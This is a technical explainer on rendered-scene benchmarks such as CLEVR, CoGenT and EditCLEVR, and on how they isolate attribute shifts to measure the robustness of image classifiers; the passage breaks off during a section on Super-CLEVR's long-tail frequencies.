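# Rendered-scene benchmarks for attribute shifts: what they show about the robustness of image classifiers

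## Attributes, distribution shift and rendered test images

A rendered-scene benchmark is a set of test images that graphics software computes from a description of objects, lights and a camera. Researchers use these images to find out which properties of a scene a computer vision model depends on. For example, a tester can edit the description to turn a red cube blue, leave the rest of the scene unchanged, and check whether the model still recognises a cube. The best-known source of these tests is CLEVR, a collection of images of simple coloured blocks that researchers at Stanford University and Facebook published in December 2016. Most of the disagreement about the value of these benchmarks arises because the blocks look very little like anything vision systems are used to recognise in practice.

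### What accuracy measures

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixel values of an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cube" or "sphere". Developers collect images with correct labels, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers match most of those labels. Before training, developers set aside part of the collection, usually at random, to test whether the classifier also works on images it hasn't trained on. Its accuracy is the fraction of these held-out images that it labels correctly.

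The random split guards against memorisation but not much else, because both parts of the collection come from the same source and share any accidental patterns in it. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) illustrated this with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Every star was in the top right or bottom left of the image, and every moon was in the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but fell to random guessing when the link between shape and position was broken, because it had learnt the positions. At least three rules fit the original pictures: classifying by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. More pictures with the same layout could not have distinguished between these rules. Geirhos and colleagues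 use the word "shortcut" for a rule that does well on standard tests and fails when conditions change.

Shortcuts also occur in medical images. The same authors describe a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learnt to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) reports a COVID-19 classifier with a test accuracy of 88.6% that relied on text in the images. It wrongly flagged 40% of the negative cases from one of its image sources. Standard testing revealed neither shortcut. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, give the general reason, which is that held-out images often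 contain the same spurious correlations as the training images, meaning links between an irrelevant property and the right label that do not hold elsewhere. A high test score can therefore overstate how well the model will generalise.

Models trained on much larger and more varied data still have this problem. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models that answer questions about images in text. OpenAI's o3 answered 85% of ordinary questions correctly, but only 50% of questions about images containing a misleading cue, where guessing would give about 41%. The size of this gap is hard to interpret because the ordinary questions were different questions, and the researchers kept only cases in which the cue had lowered the score of at least one of three other models by 30 points or more. The result therefore shows that such cues can still mislead a strong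 model of 2025, but gives little indication of how often they do so in everyday use.

### Attributes, shift and robustness

An attribute is a property of an object or scene that can take several values, such as colour, size, material or the direction of the light. Some authors call it a "factor of variation". If the task is to name the shape of an object, then shape is the label and colour is a nuisance attribute, which means it should not affect the answer.

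Suppose a classifier trains on equal numbers of cubes and spheres, where 95% of the cubes are red and 95% of the spheres are blue. A classifier that ignores shape and answers "cube" whenever it detects red will be right on 95% of the training images and about 95% of the held-out images, but it will label every blue cube a sphere. On a test set where both shapes come in both colours equally often, its accuracy falls to 50%, the same as guessing, while a classifier that used shape would be as accurate as before.

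The cubes themselves did not change between the two tests. What changed is how often each colour goes with each shape. A distribution shift is any difference between the population of images a model trained on and the population it faces at test; an attribute shift is the case where the difference lies in how often attribute values, or combinations of them, occur. Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, make this exact. Write $x$ for an image and $y^{1:K}$ for its $K$ attributes, one of which is the label. Then the probability of meeting an image with given attributes splits in two:

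$$p(y^{1:K}, x) = p(y^{1:K})\, p(x \mid y^{1:K})$$

The factor $p(y^{1:K})$ is how often each combination of attributes occurs, and $p(x \mid y^{1:K})$ is what images with those attributes look like. Wiles and colleagues assume that training and test data differ only in how often the combinations occur. In the example, blue goes from 5% of cubes to 50%, but blue cubes look the same. A model that has had access only to the training data is robust to the shift if it keeps its performance when those frequencies change. Robustness is specific to the shift, so a classifier that performs well on new colours may still fail on new sizes.

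The assumption is easy to overlook. A tester can make it true with rendered scenes, since the same program draws the training and test images, but with photographs someone has to argue that it holds. If a hospital buys a new scanner and "scanner" is not on the list of attributes, the way a sick lung looks in a scan also changes, and the separation fails.

### Why photographs hide the cause of an error

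Photographs differ from one another in many ways at once, which makes it hard to do without rendering and look for what a classifier's misclassified photographs have in common. *ImageNet-X* (Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2022) measured these differences in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Trained annotators compared each of the 50,000 validation images with three typical images of the same category and marked which of 16 factors set it apart. They marked pose on about 80% of the images and background on about as many. One photograph, of a cow in the water at a beach, differs from the typical cows in pose, background, colour and size within the frame; part of the animal is also missing from the picture, and another object blocks part of it. If a classifier gets this cow wrong, any of these six differences could explain the error, and a single photograph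 can't show which.

Pooling many photographs can show which attributes are associated with a classifier's errors, but not whether they cause them. Idrissi and colleagues found that images with unusual texture, a partly blocked object or an unusual subtype (a rare breed, say) were about twice as frequent among the mistakes of a Vision Transformer, a common type of classifier, as in the whole set. This correlation could mislead in at least two ways. First, categories differ in what varies. Dogs in ImageNet vary more than other categories in pose and background and less in colour, so an apparent effect of pose could partly be due to the dog categories themselves. Second, ImageNet has labelling errors. When Idrissi and colleagues scored the original labels against corrected ones, the accuracy for each factor matched that of the best models, so some of the apparent difficulty with texture may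 come from wrong labels.

Some attributes can't be labeled by eye. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied the faint traces that cameras and image compression leave in pixels. They found that in a large collection of captioned web images, football pictures tend to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. To test whether a classifier would exploit such a link, they recompressed the ImageNet training images so that each category had its own JPEG setting, applied with an adjustable probability. As the link grew strong, the trained networks got worse at the original test images and better at test images compressed by the same scheme. A weak link did not noticeably reduce accuracy, and the natural link between category and JPEG setting in ImageNet is weak (0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1), so JPEG compression alone probably explains few of classifiers'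 puzzling errors. The experiment worked because the researchers could set one attribute at will, which isn't possible for most attributes of an existing photograph, such as the color of a cow.

### CLEVR

Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues (2016) made a similar criticism of visual question answering (VQA), the task of answering a written question about an image, in *CLEVR*. Existing VQA datasets contained biases that let a model answer without properly using the image. For example, people mostly ask "What covers the ground?" about pictures with snow in them, so a model can often answer "snow" correctly without using the picture. When a model failed on these datasets, nobody could tell whether it had failed to recognise an object, reasoned badly, or lacked common knowledge.

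The name, pronounced "clever", refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic before audiences in Germany in the early 1900s. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was reacting to small involuntary movements by the questioner. Because Hans's answers had been right, this could be discovered only by changing the test conditions.

CLEVR has only 96 kinds of object. Each object is a cube, sphere or cylinder, small or large, made of shiny metal or matte rubber, and coloured gray, red, blue, green, brown, purple, cyan or yellow. Each scene contains three to ten objects, and the full set has 100,000 images and nearly a million questions. Every image comes with the scene description that the graphics program used to draw it, a machine-readable list of the objects, their attributes and their positions.

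The generator picks the attributes of each object at random, so in the standard set colour carries no information about shape. Johnson and colleagues tested for leftover bias with a model that received the questions but not the images. On questions about an object's attributes it did about as well as guessing, scoring close to 50% for size (two possible values), 12.5% for colour (eight), 50% for material (two) and 33.3% for shape (three). Some bias remained in other types of question. The model reached 42% on counting questions, and 60% on questions about whether some object exists, where chance is 50%. Johnson and colleagues suspect that longer questions more often have the answer "no". Since the att
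ributes showed no such bias, a tester who wants colour to predict shape, as with the red cubes, has to build in that correlation and can decide how strong to make it.

Researchers had built controlled image sets before. NYU's *NORB* (2004) contains photographs of 50 single-coloured toys, each taken from 36 directions and 9 heights under 6 lightings. It shows that control is possible with a real camera if the subjects are limited to toys on a stand. *dSprites* (Matthey, Higgins and colleagues, 2017), from about the same time as CLEVR, instead has 737,280 images of flat white shapes, covering every combination of shape, scale, rotation and position.

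CLEVR's rendering software is still in use. *CVT-Bench* (2026) used it to make 100 scenes for testing how well current models keep track of objects when the viewpoint changes, and added 100 real indoor scenes to see whether the findings would hold beyond the rendered ones.

### The models that take these tests

CLEVR is a question-answering test, so many of the models with published CLEVR results are not image classifiers, and it matters which kind of model produced a result. A convolutional network, for years the standard image classifier, slides small pattern detectors across the whole image, so it responds to a pattern in much the same way wherever the pattern appears. Geirhos and colleagues note that this design would have prevented the location shortcut in their stars and moons example. A visual question answering (VQA) model takes an image and a question and returns an answer. The ones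 Johnson and colleagues tested combined the output of a convolutional network, already trained on ImageNet photographs, with that of a separate component that encoded the question. An object-centric model divides an image into objects and represents each with its own set of numbers, usually without training labels that mark where the objects are. A vision-language model, such as o3, is a large general model trained on large amounts of images and text that replies in free text to almost any request about a picture.

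When a classifier gets the colour of a cube wrong, the error points to how the network represents colour and shape. A VQA model may also make this error because it mishandled the question or picked out the wrong cube, so its errors are weaker evidence about classifiers.

### Control and realism

*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) tested people and networks on synthetic objects against an empty background, first in their usual position and then rotated. The paper acknowledges that such images are not entirely realistic. But because only the rotation changes, any difference in performance between the two positions must come from it. Ordinary photographs could not support that inference, however many were used.

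Johnson and colleagues also warned that a program with hand-written knowledge of the 96 kinds of block might do very well on CLEVR and be useless on anything else, and they advised researchers to use CLEVR together with other collections. Control lets testers identify the cause of an error, but they also need realism for the error to be relevant to a system in use. Rendered-scene benchmarks therefore raise the questions of how much of one testers must give up to get the other, and whether a cause that shows up clearly among coloured blocks also affects the same kind of model on photographs.

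## How a rendered scene changes one attribute and holds the rest fixed

A tester can edit one attribute of a rendered scene because the software sets the attributes first and then computes the image from them. How well the edit isolates that attribute depends on how the software builds the scene.

### CLEVR's generator

CLEVR's generator first picks objects and their attributes at random and puts each object at a random position on flat ground. According to *CURI* (2020), a concept-learning test that used the same software, the ground is a square running from −3 to +3 along each axis, and every position on it is equally likely.

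Some layouts then fail the placement rules. Johnson and colleagues required that no two objects intersect, that every object is at least partly visible, and that the centres of any two objects are at least a small distance apart in the image, both horizontally and vertically. They added the last rule because CLEVR's questions use words like "left of" and "behind", which become ambiguous when two objects nearly line up.

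The generator also shifts the lights and the camera by small random amounts. The camera's position is otherwise fixed, at (7.48, −6.50, 5.34) according to *NeRF-VAE* (2021), so nearly all CLEVR images show the ground from above and from the same side. Blender, a 3D graphics program, then renders the picture, and the software saves the scene description. CLEVR's description, called a scene graph, also records which objects are left of, right of, in front of or behind which others. One object is behind another if it lies further along the camera's viewing direction, projected onto the ground. Johnson and colleagues released the code as well as the images, so anyone can render new scenes or change the rules.

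### Editing a scene and comparing groups of photographs

To find out whether colour affects a classifier, a tester can take a saved description, replace "red" with "blue" for one cube, and render the scene again with the same lights and camera. Write $s$ for everything about the scene except the colour of that cube, and let $c(s, \text{colour})$ be 1 if the classifier names the shape correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Over $n$ scenes, the effect of the change on accuracy is

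$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[c(s_i, \text{blue}) - c(s_i, \text{red})\right]$$

This is an intervention, because the tester sets the colour and sees both terms for every scene. A collection of photographs gives only one term per scene, since nobody has a picture of the same cow at the same moment in another colour. The tester has to compare the averages of two groups of photographs, which may also differ in $s$.

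Holding other attributes fixed can change the conclusion, as Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) found in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, which examined classifiers that label faces as male or female. An earlier study had tested three commercial systems on portraits of members of six national parliaments in Scandinavia and Africa, and all three made markedly more errors on dark-skinned women than on other groups. But almost none of the light-skinned women in these portraits have short hair, so hair length is correlated with skin colour, and the comparison can't show which of them causes the errors. Balakrishnan and colleagues trained two classifiers that showed the same pattern on a replica of the portrait set. They then tested them on synthetic faces, varying chosen attributes while holding the others constant. This time they found biases linked to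 gender, hair length, age and facial hair, but not skin colour. They did not retest the commercial systems, so the result doesn't rule out skin-colour bias in those, but it shows that comparing groups can lead researchers to blame the wrong attribute.

Balakrishnan and colleagues generated their faces with a neural network trained on photographs, which can't guarantee that only one attribute changes. If long hair and smooth chins go together in the training photographs, lengthening the hair may also remove a beard. They therefore asked people to rate the attributes of every generated face, and used the ratings to correct for unwanted changes. Current image-editing models still need human checks. For *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026), researchers told Google's Gemini to alter one property of an image and preserve the background, lighting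 and camera angle. They accepted 88.9% of the colour edits and 90.2% of the shape edits, but only 36.4% of the edits that changed a count, such as the number of an animal's legs. A graphics program changes the scene's description exactly as specified, though the change may have side effects in the image.

### Balanced sampling and matched pairs

The standard CLEVR set uses balanced random sampling instead of edited scenes, so red cubes and blue cubes have the same kinds of neighbours and positions on average. The difference in accuracy between the two groups then estimates the same $\Delta$ as an edit would. In a small set, the blue cubes might happen to be further from the camera, but such chance differences shrink as the set grows. *CURI* counted attribute values in 990,000 images from CLEVR's renderer and found their distribution largely uniform.

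The two images in a matched pair differ only in the edited attribute, so no other difference between scenes can explain a change in the classifier's answer. Suppose a classifier correctly names the shape of 900 out of 1,000 red cubes and 880 out of 1,000 blue ones. If the cubes come from 2,000 different scenes, the standard error of the difference is about 1.4 percentage points, so the 2-point gap could easily be chance. Suppose instead that they come from 1,000 scenes, each rendered in both colours, and that the classifier is right only on the red version in 30 scenes and only on the blue version in 10. The gap is still 2 points, but its standard error is about 0.6, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The tester can also examine the 40 scenes where changing the colour changed whether the classifier was right.

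High accuracy on a balanced set can hide failures on particular scenes. Mouselinos, Michalewski and Malinowski (2022), in *Measuring CLEVRness*, studied seven question-answering models, six of which scored above 93% on CLEVR. They trained a separate program to move the objects in a scene until the model changed its answer. After each move, the software re-ran the question on the new scene graph and rejected the move if the correct answer had changed. It also rejected layouts that went outside CLEVR's boundaries, since otherwise the program could have succeeded by spreading the scene out until the objects looked tiny. Even within these limits, the program easily found layouts that changed the high-scoring models' answers. Because it searched for bad cases, the results don't measure how often the models fail on randomly chosen scenes, but they do show that the models' answers depended on positions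 that should have made no difference.

Some recent tests edit a scene without holding everything else fixed. *ReCoG* (Yu and Kweon, 2026) uses a chain of 20 CLEVR scenes, each differing from the one before by one or two edits, such as a blue object turning green. A system built on a vision-language model sees one example of each scene and then has to recognise which of the 20 an image shows. In the most complex scenes tested, the paper's own method recognised the target 74.4% of the time when the nearest alternatives differed by one edit, and 81.4% when they differed by two. But the images of a scene also come from different viewpoints, so an error could mean that the system missed the edit or that it failed to recognise the scene from a new angle.

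### EditCLEVR

*EditCLEVR* (Gadehothur Karnam and Sathish, 2026), a workshop paper from July 2026, makes the fullest use of matched pairs so far. It uses 20,000 pairs of rendered scenes, with three to six objects in each scene. In most pairs, the scenes differ in exactly one attribute of one object: its colour, material, size or shape. The paper tests models that represent each object by its own vector (a list of numbers), rather than classifiers. It examines whether editing one object changes that object's vector in the right way and leaves the other vectors unchanged.

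To read attributes out of the vectors, Gadehothur Karnam and Sathish trained a simple decoder, called a probe, for each attribute. They set aside 10,000 pairs for training and 1,000 for validation, and divided the other 9,000 into four suites:

- 3,000 pairs with ordinary edits, drawn in the same way as the training pairs.
- 2,000 pairs with no edit at all, where the second image is the same scene rendered with a new random seed (the number that starts the renderer's random choices). Any movement of the vectors here is drift.
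- 2,000 pairs in which another object has the same colour and shape, as a distractor.
- 2,000 pairs with new combinations of colour and shape. In training, cubes are gray, blue, brown or yellow and cylinders are red, green, purple or cyan. In this suite they swap colours, so that a red cube is a held-out combination.

Spheres come in all eight colours throughout, and edits to size or material do not directly test the link between colour and shape. The paper therefore gives separate results for 327 core pairs from the last suite whose edits change the colour or shape of a cube or cylinder.

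The main score counts a pair as correct only if the probes get every attribute of every object right in the second image, and detect the real edit and no other change between the images. A scene has 12 to 24 attribute values, so small errors add up. If each value were right 95% of the time, independently of the others, all 18 values in a typical scene would be right only about 40% of the time.

The first three models in the table are pretrained image networks that received the true outline of each object. Slot Attention and DINOSAUR find the objects on their own. The next three use outlines from SAM 2, a model that divides images into regions. The last combines DINOSAUR's outlines with DINO's features.

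| Model | Strict score, ordinary edits | Strict score, swapped colours (core) | New value of edited attribute right (core) | Drift without an edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO, true outlines | 81.7% | 13.5% | 78.7% | 0.240 |
| DINOv2, true outlines | 63.4% | 4.4% | 31.0% | 0.230 |
| SigLIP 2, true outlines | 86.2% | 12.3% | 98.0% | 0.270 |
| Slot Attention | 1.1% | 0.0% | 86.3% | 0.073 |
| DINOSAUR | 64.0% | 2.1% | 39.5% | 0.116 |
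| SAM 2 with DINO | 48.5% | 11.1% | 79.8% | 0.264 |
| SAM 2 with DINOv2 | 55.7% | 6.1% | 40.6% | 0.248 |
| SAM 2 with SigLIP 2 | 51.2% | 6.1% | 94.2% | 0.284 |
| DINOSAUR outlines with DINO | 11.2% | 0.9% | 54.7% | 0.070 |

The strict score falls sharply when the colours swap, even for models given the exact location of each object, so a failure to find the objects can't be the whole explanation. The small size of the core can't fully explain the drop either, because with 327 pairs the sampling error on a score near 13% is about four points either way, and DINO's score fell by 68 points.

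The pretrained networks were frozen, so only the probes could have learnt that cubes are never red. The drop therefore shows that a simple decoder trained on these vectors under one palette performs badly under the other, but it does not establish that the networks themselves confuse colour with shape. Gadehothur Karnam and Sathish repeated the test with a more flexible probe, a small neural network. SigLIP 2's strict score on ordinary edits rose from 86.2% to 93.0%, but its score on the core fell from 12.3% to 2.1%. The core score may have fallen because the stronger probe learnt the training palette more thoroughly.

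SigLIP 2 also shows why it's worth checking the whole scene. Its probes gave the right new value for the edited attribute in 98.0% of the core pairs. They did so without detecting any other change in 39.8%, even counting pairs where they misread another attribute the same way in both images. So in most of the core pairs, the probes also reported at least one change that hadn't happened.

Distractors made little difference (DINO scored 82.3% with them and 81.7% without), but extra objects had a larger effect. Across the three edited suites combined, SigLIP 2's strict score fell from 73.8% in scenes with three objects to 60.1% in scenes with six. Part of this fall is due to the strict scoring, since scenes with more objects have more values to get right.

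The drift figures are average distances on a scale from 0 (no movement) to 2 (the maximum), so the pretrained networks' vectors moved noticeably even when nothing in the scene had changed. In the ordinary edits, the edited object accounted for only 38.6% of the total movement of DINO's vectors, and the rest came from objects that nobody had edited. Some of that may be rendering noise, and some may reflect real changes, such as a new shadow falling on a neighbour. The paper does not subtract drift from its other scores, so the two can't be separated. Low drift also doesn't necessarily make a model better. DINOSAUR, the last model in the table, had the lowest drift but one of the lowest strict scores. Its outlines take in many pixels beyond the object, and an average over such a large area probably changes little whatever happens to one block.

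### One setting, several visual changes

When a tester changes one entry in the scene description, several things may change in the image. Changing an object's colour has the smallest side effects because it doesn't change the outlines, although a gray cube stands out less from CLEVR's gray background than a red one does.

An object that doubles in width covers about four times as many pixels, hides more of whatever is behind it and casts a bigger shadow. If it still rests on the ground, its centre also moves up. A classifier that does worse on small objects might have trouble with size itself, or it might just have too few pixels to work with. An object's size in the image also depends on its distance from the camera. *Unsupervised Object Detection with Theoretical Guarantees* (2024) used CLEVR's generator to make several datasets with objects of different sizes. After perspective, the objects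 in one set measured 15 to 24 pixels and those in the next 17 to 27, so the two ranges mostly overlapped.

In *Super-CLEVR*, a question-answering benchmark with vehicles in place of blocks, Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) varied how often each shape, colour and material occurred but kept the distribution of sizes fixed, reasoning that smaller objects are harder to recognise. If small objects had become more common in the test images, accuracy could have fallen because the images were harder, even for a model unaffected by the shift itself.

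Object size also interacts with visibility rules. *Object-Centric Image Generation with Factored Depths, Locations, and Appearances* (2020) describes a CLEVR variant whose makers enlarged the objects to create more overlap and lowered the minimum number of visible pixels per object from 50 to 10, in 96×96-pixel images. An object can therefore meet a visibility rule even when too little of it shows for anyone to identify its shape.

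Changing an object's material from rubber to metal makes it shiny, so it now shows highlights from the lights and reflections of nearby objects. A red metal cube beside a blue cylinder may have bluish patches. The strength of the reflections depends on the layout. In the CLEVR-style scenes rendered for *Generating Annotated High-Fidelity Images Containing Multiple Coherent Objects* (2020), a reflection might be visible only when a second object stood close to the central one. So if a classifier names the colours of metal objects less accurately than those of rubber ones, the cause could be the reflections and not the metal itself. A tester could check this by rendering the same metal object with no neighbours.

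Placement rules can also make randomly sampled attributes less balanced. Large objects collide and hide each other more often than small ones, so rules against collisions and hidden objects reject layouts with large objects more often. If the generator replaces each rejected scene with an entirely new one, large objects end up slightly too rare, especially in crowded scenes. *CURI*'s largely uniform counts suggest that the effect is small, but its scenes had only two to five objects, while CLEVR's have up to ten. In matched pairs, enlarging an object may also make it overlap its neighbour. If the tester discards such pairs, the remaining size edits come from less crowded scenes than the colour edits do.

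A rule about one attribute can distort another, seemingly unrelated one. *CountVideoBench* (2026), which tests whether models can count objects in rendered videos, requires objects to be at least 3 units apart. When the camera is higher, the area available for objects is too small to space them that far apart, so the generator effectively excludes higher cameras. The camera's angle from the vertical ranged only from 58.2° to 65.0°, with a mean of 63.1° and a standard deviation of 1.4°. Measuring the angles in the finished set revealed the problem.

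Conversely, an edit to the description can leave the image unchanged. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) uses objects built out of blocks, and its generator has a filter against hidden blocks. The filter checks only outlines, so it accepts a block whose removal would alter the outline, even if none of the block's faces is visible. No model could tell such a block's colour from the images. The researchers wrote a separate program that recoloured, removed or added single blocks in all 100 test objects to find any case where the images don't determine the answer.

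### Leftover biases and how to check for them

CLEVR's controls left some biases, so a model without the image could reach 60% on existence questions and 42% on counting. A second image-blind baseline always gave the most common answer for the type of question. It scored 50% on existence questions, so "yes" and "no" were equally common and the other model's extra ten points came from the wording. It scored 35% on counting, so some counts were much more common than others. Johnson and colleagues could not make all counts equally common, because a scene has at most ten objects and a question usually concerns only a few of them. Their generator favoured an even spread of answers but did not enforce it.

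One of the question-answering models that received the image scored about 42% on counting, no better than the image-blind baseline. This is well above the 9% expected from random guessing among the eleven possible answers, zero to ten, but it gives no evidence that the model used the image to count. The best model reached 52%, and its ten-point lead over the baseline is evidence that it did use the image.

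Image classifiers take no question as input, so they need a different kind of blind baseline. A tester can train a small model to predict the label from one nuisance measurement, such as the object's area in pixels or its height in the image. If that model predicts the label better than chance, the test set contains a shortcut.

The scene graph helps to find another kind of shortcut. A model may be able to answer a question about the purple cube in front of the yellow sphere just by finding a purple cube in the lower half of the picture. Johnson and colleagues identified these questions by replacing "in front of the sphere" with "in the front half of the image" and checking whether the answer stayed the same. When they left these questions out, their best model did significantly worse on questions about attributes.

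Even when a benchmark's scenes are described exactly, its makers can add mistakes later. For *VLM-UQBench* (2026), researchers wrote 600 new questions with answers about CLEVR scenes, and an audit against the scene graphs flagged 138 of them. Of the 150 questions about spatial relations, 94 were faulty, mostly because they referred to an object that wasn't unique. The researchers could find and remove these faults with a program, whereas with photographs someone would have had to check all 600 questions by eye.

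Re-rendering the unedited scene, as in EditCLEVR, also guards against a model reacting to traces of a processing step that only the edited images have been through. The researchers who edited images with Gemini likewise had Gemini regenerate the unedited images, so that both versions came from the same source.

The most useful check for size is pixel area. The renderer can save a mask of each object, from which a tester can count its visible pixels. The tester can then compare small and large objects that cover the same area, or move the camera closer until a small object covers as much of the image as a large one did. If the gap in accuracy closes, the small objects were harder to classify because they covered too few pixels. If it remains, the tester still has to rule out the shadows and the hidden neighbours before attributing the gap to size.

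## Kinds of attribute shift and how the loss of accuracy is measured

A tester who can set an object's attributes can also choose how often each value occurs, with different frequencies for the training and test images. These frequencies determine which weakness a benchmark can reveal. They also affect the measured loss of accuracy, sometimes as much as the model does.

### Four ways to change the frequencies

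In the framework of Wiles and colleagues, a shift changes only how often each combination of attribute values occurs, from $p_{\text{train}}(y^{1:K})$ in training to $p_{\text{test}}(y^{1:K})$ at test time. In their experiments, every combination is equally common at test time.

The table gives an invented example with 600 images per set, in which shape is the label and colour is the nuisance attribute.

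| | Red cubes | Blue cubes | Green cubes | Red spheres | Blue spheres | Green spheres |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test set | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Training, spurious correlation | 180 | 20 | 100 | 20 | 180 | 100 |
| Training, rare value | 145 | 145 | 10 | 145 | 145 | 10 |
| Training, unseen value | 150 | 150 | 0 | 150 | 150 | 0 |
| Training, held-out combination | 0 | 150 | 150 | 200 | 50 | 50 |

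With a spurious correlation, colour helps to predict shape in training but not at test. If $y^l$ is the label and $y^a$ the nuisance attribute, then

$$p_{\text{train}}(y^l \mid y^a) \neq p_{\text{train}}(y^l), \qquad p_{\text{test}}(y^l \mid y^a) = p_{\text{test}}(y^l)$$

In the example, 180 of the 200 red training objects are cubes, compared with half of the red test objects. The three colours are each as common in the training set as in the test set, so the model has plenty of examples of each.

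In a rare-value shift, which Wiles and colleagues call low-data drift, some value $v$ of the attribute is much rarer in training than in testing: $p_{\text{train}}(y^a = v) \ll p_{\text{test}}(y^a = v)$. Only 20 of the 600 training objects are green, compared with a third of the test objects. Colour does not predict shape here, so there is no shortcut to learn, but 20 green objects may be too few to learn from.

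An unseen-value shift is the extreme case, with $p_{\text{train}}(y^a = v) = 0$ and $p_{\text{test}}(y^a = v) > 0$. Wiles and colleagues also require the training data to include at least two other values of the attribute. A model trained on cubes and spheres in both red and blue can learn that colour doesn't matter, but one trained only on red objects can't.

A held-out combination is a pair of values $u$ and $v$ that occurs at test but never in training, so $p_{\text{train}}(y^l = u, y^a = v) = 0$, although each value occurs separately in training. The training set in the example has 300 cubes and 200 red objects, but no red cube. Holding out a combination always makes the attributes correlated in training, because if shape and colour were independent, some red objects would be cubes. Attributes can also be correlated when no combination is held out. The correlated training set above includes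 every combination, and a model could learn from its 20 blue cubes, which are counterexamples to the correlation.

The shifts also differ in what a developer could do about them. A developer who knew the test frequencies could weight each training image by $p_{\text{test}}(y^{1:K})/p_{\text{train}}(y^{1:K})$. The 20 blue cubes in the correlated set would then count five times each, which together with the other weights would remove the correlation. The ten green cubes in the rare-value set would count ten times each, but this would add no new images of green cubes. Weighting can't help when green objects or red cubes are missing from the training set altogether.

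Wiles and colleagues describe their three shifts as building blocks for more complex ones. The joint frequencies of two attributes factor as $p(y^l, y^a) = p(y^l \mid y^a)\,p(y^a)$. Rare-value and unseen-value shifts change $p(y^a)$, and a spurious correlation changes $p(y^l \mid y^a)$, so the three shifts cover both factors. A held-out combination is the extreme case of a correlation, where $p_{\text{train}}(y^l \mid y^a)$ is zero for some pair of values.

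### When the images themselves change

A new camera that records reds as darker, or a new scanner at a hospital, would break the assumption that $p(x \mid y^{1:K})$ stays the same. Red cubes would be as common as before but look different, so a change in attribute frequencies could not describe the shift. The assumption can also fail for rendered scenes. Camera height is not one of CLEVR's listed attributes, so rendering the test scenes from higher up would produce different images from the same attributes.

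The formula also covers a new camera if "camera" is added to the list of attributes, because the new camera is then an unseen value of that attribute. Wiles and colleagues similarly treat the hospital as an attribute of tissue images and the camera's location as an attribute of wildlife photographs. But this single attribute combines the sensor, the lens, the viewing angle and the local vegetation, so a tester can't trace a drop in accuracy to any one of them. There is also less reason to expect a model to remain accurate, since it may have learnt to ignore the differences between three cameras, while the fourth differs in a way that was absent from the training images.

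Attributes other than the listed ones may also shift. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a gender classifier whose training photographs show older women and younger men. The researcher has chosen the link between age and gender but cannot also make other attributes, such as skin tone, uniform. If skin tone varies with age in the collection, some of the loss of accuracy blamed on age may be due to skin tone.

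### CoGenT changes only the pairing

Johnson and colleagues made a compositional test called CoGenT from two versions of CLEVR. In condition A, cubes are gray, blue, brown or yellow, cylinders are one of the other four colours, and spheres can be any of the eight. Condition B swaps the palettes of the cubes and cylinders. EditCLEVR later used the same palettes.

Condition A therefore allows 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 of the 24 possible pairs of shape and colour. Condition B also allows 16, and the eight sphere pairs are the only ones in both. If the generator draws the three shapes equally often, a third of the objects in A are cubes and a quarter of those are gray, while a third are spheres and an eighth of those are gray:

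$$p_A(\text{gray}) = \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{1}{8} = \tfrac{1}{8}$$

In condition B, the gray objects are cylinders and spheres, and their combined share of objects is the same as in condition A. Each of the other seven colours also keeps the same share, so no colour is rare or unseen, and only the pairing of colour with shape changes.

A classifier that uses only colour illustrates how strong this shift is. Suppose it calls every gray, blue, brown or yellow object a cube and every other object a cylinder. In condition A, two-thirds of the objects in each of those four colours are cubes, and two-thirds of the objects in each other colour are cylinders, so the classifier is right 67% of the time. On the standard CLEVR set, where colour and shape are independent, its accuracy falls by 33 points to 33%, the same as guessing. On condition B it is never right, a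 loss of 67 points.

The difference arises because standard CLEVR removes the correlation, while condition B reverses it for cubes and cylinders. *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) presents a benchmark with reversed correlations, using AI-generated, photograph-like pictures of four dog breeds against six backgrounds. In one version, the training images show bulldogs and dachshunds on beaches and in snow, and Labradors and corgis in mountains and deserts. The test images swap the backgrounds between the two groups of breeds. Lynch and colleagues call this a many-to-many correlation because it links a group of classes to a group of backgrounds. CoGenT is similar in that it links each of two shapes to a group of four colours.

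A classifier can lose quite different amounts of accuracy under two shifts of the same kind. A standard convolutional network scored 47.0% on the version with beaches and snow, and 72.5% on another many-to-many version that paired the breeds and backgrounds differently. Lynch and colleagues had no theoretical explanation for this. They chose the versions partly by how well a standard classifier did on them, so the gap is probably larger than it would be between two pairings picked at random.

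The spheres in CoGenT serve as a control. They have the same mix of colours in conditions A and B, so accuracy on them should hardly change, and a large change would mean that something besides the pairing had shifted. They also hide part of any loss in the overall score, because they make up a third of the objects in B, and a model could get them all right while failing on every cube and cylinder. Johnson and colleagues therefore reported accuracy on questions about spheres separately from accuracy on questions about cubes and cylinders.

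### Super-CLEVR's long tail

Li and colleagues designed part of Super-CLEVR around rare values. They put the values of an attribute in order and made the frequency of the $i$-th value proportional to $a^{-i}$:

$$p_i = \frac{a^{-i}}{\sum_j a^{-j}}$$

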